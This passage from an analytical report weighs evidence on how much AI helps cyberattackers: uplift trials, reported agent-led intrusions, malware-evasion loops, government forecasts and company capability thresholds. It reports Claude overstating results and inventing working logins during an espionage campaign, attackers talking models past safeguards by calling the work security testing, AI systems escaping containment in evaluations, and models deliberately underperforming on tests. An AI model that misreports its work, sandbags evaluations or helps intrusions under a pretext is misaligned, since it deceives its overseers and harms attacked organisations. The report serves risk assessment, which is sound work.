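| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Obtained findings on internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested targets outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The assisted person scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who reached internal machines was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 70 points if the two groups are treated as independent. However, someone working without AI had the highest individual score, 158.

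The agent's own score would have been a poor guide to this uplift. It outscored the average assisted person but found nothing on the internal machines, which most assisted people reached. Yu and colleagues infer that people and AI together can get further than either alone. The inference may be right, but it rests on one run of the agent. An agent that gets inside 30% of the time still has a 70% chance of failing in any single run. Of the 13 assisted people who got in, 12 did so through the same application, while the agent kept working on a different one, so another run might have gone differently.

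Assisted testers also made more mistakes. They took 505 actions against targets outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by the unaided group, though four people took most of the 505. Scope limits don't bind criminals, but needless activity can alert defenders, and the study did not measure detection. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the assisted testers' findings, compared with about a fifth of the unaided testers' findings.

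### Do novices gain more than experts?

The RAND estimates suggest that AI helps human attackers, and so does a randomised study of reverse engineering. Both attackers and defenders use reverse engineering to work out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each, with AI help on one chosen at random. They graded each written explanation of a program out of 8 and divided the grade by the minutes spent.

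By this measure, the novices improved by about 98% with AI, while the experts showed no significant change. The assisted novices' results did not differ significantly from the experts', but groups of 24 are too small to show that the two were equal. Participants used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could not run the programs, so the result may not apply to current agents or to whole attacks.

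Results from competitions are less consistent. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest, 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes the same event as a success for elite teams, whose output was up to 4.1 times higher, and a disappointment for less skilled ones. Both could be accurate, since solve rate and output are different measures. But teams chose whether to enter as AI-assisted or human-only, so the effect of AI can't be separated from differences between the teams that signed up.

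*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who had an AI assistant in a 24-hour contest. The study had no unaided control group, so it cannot measure how much the assistant helped. The best autonomous agent, tested on the same new challenges, would have come second among the human teams, at a cost of about $96. Weak prompts and missing context often held people back more than the model's reasoning did. A test of assisted novices may therefore underestimate what they could achieve by handing the whole task to an autonomous agent.

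### Why there are so few trials

Randomised trials of AI-assisted attacks remain rare. They need many participants, each for several hours, and experts are particularly hard to recruit. Basque and colleagues built an online platform so that people could take part whenever they had time. Researchers must also confine the attacks to isolated practice systems, and a trial that works well may teach novices how to attack.

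It is increasingly hard to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Either would make the measured uplift too small. The RAND researchers also found that the change in models over a few months can be larger than the difference a trial was designed to measure.

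*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for describing in detail how people use AI instead of testing statistically whether uplift occurred. Such descriptions help find where people get stuck, but a forecaster estimating how many more attacks will succeed needs a number and a margin of error. Another biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), has a design worth copying, with four groups: experts, unaided novices, assisted novices and models alone. This design can show both how much AI helps novices and how much of the model's ability they fail to use.

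### Adoption, cost and harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in February 2025 that capability tests alone are not enough to determine the risk. They said attackers' adoption of a capability depends on whether AI makes attacks cheaper, lets one person attack many targets, requires little skill and gets past defences at least as well as existing methods. The harm, in their view, depends on who adopts the capability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it allows more people to attack.

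Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 neutrally worded technical questions that an attacker might ask during an operation, and put them to three chatbots, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests but gave correct answers to only 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. A chatbot could save an attacker some time, but someone still had to know what to ask and carry out the steps, so it neither let complete novices run whole attacks nor greatly reduced costs.

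That judgement of chatbots has held up fairly well, since the RAND trial used newer models and still found little clear uplift. The claims about skill and cost do not apply to agents, which solved all the RAND challenges for less than $20 and have since taken over a hardened practice network without step-by-step human guidance. Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipated this possibility, writing that building an agent still took "immense skill" but that easily available tools for automating the later stages of a ransomware attack would raise the risk considerably.

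Their question about defences is still mostly open, because almost all of these experiments used targets that had no active defences. There is at least some evidence on adoption. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave vague instructions and left the agent to work out the rest.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also considered the objection that broad capability tests are useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. This objection looks stronger now, because ordinary coding software could do the work of agents little more than a year after they described agents as hard to build.

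### When the agent does the work

Chatbots mattered mainly for how much they improved people's performance, but agents also reduce the work people have to do. If a beginner could not carry out an attack alone but can start an agent and give it a goal, uplift approaches the agent's own success rate. The agent's score has therefore become a better guide to how much beginners gain.

For experts, most of the change may not show up in success rates. Suppose the experts in the first example need 40 hours per target without AI, but only 2 hours of their own attention with an agent. Their success rate rises from 80% to 85%, an uplift of 5 points. But in 40 hours an expert can now attack 20 targets instead of one, and can expect 17 successes instead of 0.8. A trial that gave each participant one target would not measure this increase through success rates, so researchers should also report human time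 and money per success.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, distinguish AI that helps a person from AI that carries out an attack itself. But they measure how much AI helps a person by how many capture-the-flag exercises an agent solves alone. Since no person takes part, the results are better evidence about AI that carries out attacks itself.

The amount of labour AI saves varies widely. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the 20 assisted testers intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each. The RAND researchers hardly had to intervene. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Sixty of them mainly gave AI a goal and let it plan the work, and 46 of those 60 still had to step in at times.

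Saving labour increases the number of attacks only if labour limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, where criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models made such messages easy to write, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reports between 2022 and 2023. An industry group saw phishing fall suddenly in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. The work of writing messages was therefore probably not what had limited the number of attacks.

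## Reports of AI use in real attacks

Trials can show that AI helps people attack a practice network, but not whether criminals and spies use it against real victims. Evidence of such use comes from records that people keep for other reasons, such as an AI company's logs or a victim's report to the authorities. These records describe real attacks, but they are not a random sample, and nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI.

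### What each kind of record leaves out

An AI company's logs are often the only record of what an attacker asked a model to do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 67.3% of them, people had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That percentage covers only the attackers Anthropic caught, who were probably more careless than those it missed. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no logs with any AI company, and those who steal a customer's access key appear in the logs as that customer.

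Incident responders, whom companies call in after a break-in, can work out which machines the intruder reached and what was taken. They rarely see the intruder's screen, so they may not know whether a person or a model chose the next command. Speed is a clue, though ordinary scripts are fast too. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a sceptical analysis from spring 2026, adds that AI can remove the coding habits and language errors that investigators use to identify a group. Responders will therefore tend to miss AI use, unless they work for a firm that sells protection against it and are looking for it everywhere.

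Recovered malware sometimes contains direct evidence of AI. CSIS describes LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state hackers used, which contained ready-made instructions for a language model. Two kinds of ransomware also shared encryption flaws specific to templates from WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Good AI-written code may have no such marks, and 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, so a collection of malware samples leaves out most attacks. Finding AI in a sample also does not establish that it helped. The security company CrowdStrike judged that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than other malware.

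Victims' reports cover more attacks than any other source, but they contain the least information about AI use. A company whose customer database was stolen usually knows about the theft, but not what software the attacker used. Many victims also don't report the attack, or don't know that anyone broke in.

### PromptLock, a real file without an attack

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found samples on the scanning website VirusTotal. The program used a language model to write its malicious scripts as it ran. ESET cautioned that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept and that nobody had seen it in an attack, but many headlines left out this caution.

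About a week later it became clear that researchers at New York University had built the program as a prototype for a study of ransomware run by a language model, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during their tests. ESET updated its account to say so.

ESET's technical description of PromptLock was largely right. The file existed and contained what ESET said it contained, whereas a feature-space study offers no such file. But a file on a scanning website carries no record of who made it or why, and criminals, students and security testers all upload files there. PromptLock was evidence that somebody could build such a program, but not that criminals had done so. Even a criminal's prototype would not have shown that anyone had used it on a victim.

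### The withdrawn 80% figure

A 2025 working paper from a cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan School of Management examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed roughly 80% of them to attackers who used AI. Some of its authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk software. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without giving evidence, and Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, also criticized it harshly. The MIT group took the paper down in late 2025 and said it was being revised.

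Better evidence about each group would not have fixed the paper's headline number, because the number is based on which attackers use AI, not on which attacks involved it. Suppose ten ransomware groups carry out 100 attacks each, and eight of them each used a chatbot once to polish a ransom note. Then 80% of attacks come from "attackers who use AI", although AI played a part in only 8 of the 1,000 attacks. The paper's title turned its figure for attackers who use AI into a claim that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven.

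Other statistics have the same weakness. According to CrowdStrike figures cited by CSIS, attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. If most groups adopted AI during those two years, attacks by AI-using groups would rise sharply even if total attacks stayed flat. CSIS also notes that most of these attacks relied on existing methods.

The withdrawal does not show that ransomware groups rarely use AI. CSIS mentions one group that admitted writing parts of its code with AI. It also mentions leaked chats in which members of another group discussed using ChatGPT for phishing messages. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common AI use is among these groups.

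### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic, the attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic reports that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. Its public summary puts the number of human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

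Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the 80–90%. In one of the report's two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples would be between about 86% and 99%, so the published range probably uses another measure or includes preparation. The figure also doesn't account for how difficult each part of the work was. The attackers had built the software that divided up the tasks, and they had persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing. A campaign may depend heavily on people even if they spend only ten minutes on the important decisions.

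The report includes facts that weaken its headline. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, or by presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its summary, changing the claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original figure was therefore too high by a factor of hundreds or more, and people who had already quoted it had overstated the attack's speed.

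Critics in the security industry objected to omissions in Anthropic's 13-page report. It lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which threat reports normally include so that other companies can search their own systems for the same intruder. It also names no victim and gives no evidence for the link to China. Outsiders therefore could not confirm the account or use it to find out whether they had been attacked.

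The report partly answers this complaint. The attackers relied almost entirely on freely available security tools, so fingerprints of those files would also have matched a lot of legitimate testing. Network addresses would still have been useful. Anthropic also said it had notified the affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, which helps the victims but not a reader trying to judge the claim. The best reply came later, in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which included technical indicators for several of the cases.

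On balance, the central claim is credible, because Anthropic had the logs and published details that made both its product and the attackers look less impressive. The exact percentage and the attribution to China deserve less weight, because they depend on analysis Anthropic has not shown. The campaign is also weak evidence about uplift. State hackers broke into companies and governments long before they had AI, and the same group might have had more or fewer than a handful of successes in 30 attempts without it.

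### Criminals and spies in 2026

By the following year there were many more cases. CSIS describes how one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies. That attacker directed every stage, and the AI mostly saved time. By contrast, the low-skilled attacker in Help Net Security's report left most of the work to agents.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

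| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight, over 300,000 national identity records stolen from one government body |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | More than a terabyte taken from one company, data on about 200 customer organisations taken through another |
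| Chinese-speaking group, two of them undergraduates | Roughly 50 organisations targeted, three intrusions described |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | At least four websites taken over, about 140,000 records of people's political opinions and other data stolen |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days, in search of an unreleased Claude model that they never reached |

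These cases are stronger evidence for the operation claim than anything on a cyber range, because the victims were real and had not agreed to take part. The Russian case has some outside support, since Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical, so the table does not show what an average attacker achieves with AI.

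The list has one advantage over victims' reports in that it includes failures. If the three intrusions Anthropic described were the only successes among the 50 targets, the success rate would be about 6%. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic may not have described every success and because "targeted" can mean only that the attacker looked at an organisation's public systems.

The Russian group's work is directly relevant to the malware experiments because it involved working files, real security products and an attacker with real targets. The group's agents checked whether these products detected its malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until it went undetected, and then prepared it for use. Nothing in the account suggests that the group computed gradients or used feature vectors. It could change a program and test it again, which is slow for people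 but easy to delegate to an agent. Anthropic gives no evasion rate and says only that attackers can "at least in theory" now outpace new detections. The case therefore confirms that at least one real attacker tries this, but not how often it works or for how long.

Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift, which it defines as the additional harm that AI causes, judged by speed, scale and depth. But it has no comparison group. In one ShinyHunters case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. That is fast, but ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and the report can't show how long its members would have taken without AI. The cases of the undergraduates and the lone hacktivist suggest uplift more strongly. Anthropic thinks that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is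 a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from people who read the logs, and it fits the trials in which agents greatly improved people's results.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had spent four days attacking an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to TechRadar, Dream's evidence was an online archive of 1,395 files that it had found during routine monitoring. Dream took the files to be the agents' complete workspace and used them to reconstruct an attack in which the agents changed tactics whenever something blocked them. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the agents mapped 21 systems and cracked 85 accounts.

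Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs responded the next day. It confirmed some of this and left the rest open.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Hackers used AI agents against government agencies in July | Dream and the ministry |
| The attack came from overseas | The ministry, which named no country |
| The attackers had links to China | Press reports, but not the ministry |
| The agents stole passwords and justice ministry personnel records | Dream |
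| The agents worked without human direction | Dream's reconstruction |

The word "confirmed" in SecureWorld's headline is therefore accurate for the use of AI agents and for the target, but the claim that the attack was "fully autonomous" still depends on Dream's account. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, and it sells defences against attacks of this kind. Somebody also had to choose the target government and start the agents, and TechRadar reports that the hackers told the models the job was a routine readiness test.

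A workspace is very good evidence of what agents tried, but less reliable evidence of what they achieved, because some of it may be the agents' own notes. Claude's false claims in the 2025 campaign show how wrong such notes can be. The agents may have obtained working passwords for all 85 accounts, or they may have obtained fewer and overstated the number. Taiwan's government could settle this from its own records, but it has not published them.

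Reports disagree about when the attack began. Dream places it in early July. HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack* gives the start date as 20 July, but Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that a government institute began issuing alerts that day. HSToday probably mistook the date of the first alerts for the date of the attack. If so, the alerts came about two weeks after the intrusion.

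*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from the security company Tenable, lists the Taiwan incident among seven that occurred between November 2025 and August 2026. The list includes both deliberate attacks and cases in which AI systems escaped containment, some during evaluations. Only the deliberate attacks are evidence of what criminals and spies do with AI, so the total of seven should not go into an estimate of AI-assisted crime.

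### Have attacks increased?

Individual cases cannot show whether AI has made attacks more common. That requires totals, which gave conflicting evidence in late 2026.

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

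Although people quote the steady 1.4% as reassurance, the total number of vulnerabilities doubled, so attackers used about twice as many different flaws, provided that VulnCheck calculates the share in the same way in both years. If 2025 had 50,000 vulnerabilities, 1.4% of them is 700, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. This doesn't necessarily mean twice as many attacks, because an attacker who has 20 ways into a company instead of ten may break in just as often as before, and a single flaw can let attackers into thousands of companies.

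Reports on attacks themselves have been less alarming. In September 2026 Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described a similar situation. Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. This is compatible with VulnCheck's figures if most of the additional exploited flaws already had a fix available.

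Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes the most useful official totals. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most of the successful attacks used familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

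The drop from 204 in the previous review to 80 probably doesn't reflect a real fall in incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* quotes the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, describing the number as "fairly steady" in April 2026. At the old rate, there would already have been more than 100 such incidents by then, so the year could not have ended with 80. Either the centre changed its definition or Horne was speaking loosely. Until the NCSC explains the difference, these two numbers are not reliable evidence of a trend in either direction.

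### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC expects incidents to increase. In remarks prepared for the review's launch in November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. "Real prospect" has no defined probability, but the NCSC's formal assessments use a standard British government scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%.

| Judgement in the 2026 review | Term used | Approximate probability |
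|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a "force multiplier" | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
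| AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals | Unlikely | 25–35% |

Some of these forecasts are easier to satisfy than they sound. The Russian group in Anthropic's report already used AI at every stage of its work, so the forecast about states is nearly true today. The ransomware forecast would come true if criminals used something like LAMEHUG against a water company, even if the AI did not affect the damage. Someone planning for blackouts needs a forecast of harm, and whether the malware uses AI is a poor guide to that.

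NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment that looks ahead to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Its probabilities may therefore reflect attacks that are not publicly known. That is a reason to take them seriously, but it also means outsiders can check them only by waiting to see what happens.

Forecasts about AI attacks can be hard to check against reported attacks. The NCSC's 2025 assessment, discussed in ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, considered it unlikely that advanced attacks would be fully automated from start to finish before 2027. Security experts quoted in Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) expected fully autonomous attacks within 12 to 18 months. If Dream is right about Taiwan, the experts' timing was good. Whether the NCSC was wrong depends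 on whether the attack counts as "advanced" and on how much human direction "fully automated" allows. Even if the attack does count, it would not prove the forecast wrong, because "unlikely" meant a 25–35% chance.

### What the missing rise is worth

If AI had already made serious attacks several times as common, somebody would probably have noticed, because hospitals would be closing and insurers would be complaining. The lack of a noticeable rise is therefore good evidence against a very large effect so far, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

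Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives even odds that AI has raised the number of serious attacks by a fifth. If there has been no increase, the chance of observing none is 95%. If there has been one, reporting is so poor that the chance of missing it is 60%. After hearing that nobody has observed an increase, the person should lower the probability from 50% to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

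If reporting were better, with only a 20% chance of missing the increase, the probability that an increase had occurred would fall to about 17%. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against an increase when reporting is more complete.

There are good reasons to think that public reports give a poor picture of AI use in real attacks, partly because they appear late. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 campaign about two months after detecting it, and the September 2026 report includes operations from as far back as December. An observer in September would have known little about attacks from August, and nothing about intruders nobody had detected.

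Moderate changes are also hard to detect when the numbers are small. In a country that expects 80 nationally significant incidents a year, chance alone could easily produce anything from about 62 to 98. A real increase of a fifth, to 96, would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

It is also hard to know whether AI was involved in an attack. If criminals use agents for work they used to do themselves, the number of attacks may stay the same while AI's share of the work goes from none to almost all, and victims would notice no difference. The growing number of cases in Anthropic's reports is therefore compatible with the flat attack totals.

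Sanabria offers a different explanation for the calm. Attackers can still get into plenty of companies through flaws that are years old, and they avoid extra work unless they are forced to do it. On this view, a model that can find zero-days is worth little to most criminals for now. It could quickly become valuable if companies installed their updates, because the old methods would stop working and the new one would be available. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack for them. He wrote that in September, before GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, so attack totals from before then are weak evidence of what criminals will do with models that strong.

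## Standards of evidence for cyber capability claims and forecasts

AI companies and governments decide how to handle a new model before anyone knows what attackers will do with it. Some have written down what evidence would change their decisions. These rules describe the relevant capabilities fairly precisely, but are much less precise about how to establish that a model has them.

### What the companies' thresholds require

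OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds and gives two ways to reach each.

| Level | First way to reach it | Second way to reach it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Strong safeguards before release |
| Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help | Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

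Neither an altered feature vector nor an input that only crashes a program would count toward these thresholds. But the thresholds don't define "many" or "hardened". They also don't specify how many attempts the model may have, how much each may cost, or whether anyone is defending the target.

OpenAI compares attackers who have the model with attackers who don't in its criteria for which risks to track, not in either threshold. The harm must be one that nobody could cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Uplift can also be measured against the best tools otherwise available, a baseline that moves over time and now includes free AI models. A new model that only matches the free ones gives no uplift over them, but may give a great deal over the tools of 2021. The moving baseline is better for judging what one release adds, but it could miss a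 danger that several companies created together, which the fixed baseline would still count.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber threshold by uplift. In February 2025 the company set the threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks. In September 2025 it changed this to enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Researchers could in principle test for a tenfold saving by timing people with and without the model, but estimating expected harm also requires assumptions about who would attack and how often. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, so a company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then have less basis for holding it accountable.

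OpenAI decides for itself whether the evidence about its models is good enough. An internal group of leaders weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards, management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Under its framework, if a model deliberately does badly on tests, OpenAI should find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

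### How OpenAI rated Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra did meet it (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Saying that a model has crossed a capability threshold and saying that this can't be ruled out require different standards of proof. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold can't rule it out, but wouldn't say that it has. "Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. It also depends on effort, since a company that runs few tests can rule out very little.

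The public evidence fits the threshold only partly. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* mentions the perfect score on ExploitBench, but that benchmark uses known flaws, and the first route to Critical concerns unknown ones. More relevantly, the model found two previously unknown flaws while building exploit chains, according to a summary by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. One allowed escape from a browser's sandbox, and the other gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. Both are serious, but they do not obviously amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI also drew on expert assessments and further evaluations, so the published figures are only part of its case. The best outside support, the Zero Energy result, came almost three months after the model's release.

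The rating had practical consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. It attributes the slowdown to the Astra findings and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitored.

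OpenAI then released the model with stronger protections on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). The framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether the controls it wrote in August count as such safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing that it was uncertain the day after it reached that conclusion. But a commitment is weaker when the company works out its requirements only as a model reaches the threshold.

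### The American framework that stayed secret

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

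CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's announcement that the framework was finished. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained so on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Later that autumn, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. The agencies appear to have met the deadline, but outsiders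 cannot compare their standard of evidence with any other.

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one known provision of the framework is that its text should not be read as restricting open models once they are released. Concerns about an open model therefore have to be raised before release, when there is the least evidence about how attackers would use it.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June, and that two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6. Both events came before the framework was finished. They show that the government can influence a release whatever the framework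 contains, but they don't show what evidence the government now asks for.

Secret tests have one clear advantage, which is that developers can't train on questions they have never seen and published solutions can't leak into the results. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside check. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they work closely with the agencies whose tests they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

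The government's civilian testers may also publish less. In *CAISI Letter*, US Senator Budd (2026) raises reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its findings on leading models. The agencies could keep the test questions classified and still publish the number of attempts, the budget, the defences and the error rates, so that outsiders could judge the method without the agencies revealing the answers.

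### Guidance for people who run the tests

CAISI had started on public guidance before this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In July NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on automated testing. The advice leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, and refers readers to other documents for the extra problems that agents raise. Much of the evidence on offensive cyber capability now comes from agents, and most of the public disagreement is about how to interpret results.

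Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on agent reliability, roughly whether an agent does a job dependably each time. Reliability matters a great deal to a company that wants an agent to run its accounts but less to an attacker who can try ten times and needs one success, so an unreliable agent can still be dangerous.

Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test and quantify the uncertainty of that estimate. The distinction between performance on the test itself and performance beyond it matters for cyber ranges such as Zero Energy, where repeated runs still sample only one network.

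The best-known checklist for tests of agents is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025), by Yuxuan Zhu, who also led the work on CVE-Bench, and colleagues. It centers on two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the scoring should record a success only if the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues found that one well-known benchmark counted empty answers as successes. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

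The published standards are strongest on functionality, since OpenAI requires working exploits and the checklist requires scores that match real success. The checklist's first condition also gives evaluators a reason to read agents' logs, because an agent that looked up a flag has completed the task without the ability being tested. Google DeepMind's threshold is the most explicit about baselines. Budgets and defenders get less attention, and OpenAI's wording requires hardened targets but not active defenders. Some outside replication has been promised. For example, OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but no rule requires a rating to wait for such tests.

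### Six questions for any claim

A reader can judge a new result without these documents by asking six questions that cover most of their content. The table applies the questions to Acharya and Zhang's study of malware evasion and to GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the Zero Energy range.

| Question | Acharya and Zhang | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| What object was produced? | Altered feature vectors | Control of a simulated company's research systems |
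| Which test showed that it works? | The classifier's label changed, with no file to run | The model reached the goal in 12 of 12 runs |
| Which defences were active? | One classifier and a drift monitor | Automatic protections, some of them off, and nobody responding |
| How many attempts and how much money? | Changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations per feature, probably at trivial cost | 12 runs with a median cost of $168 |
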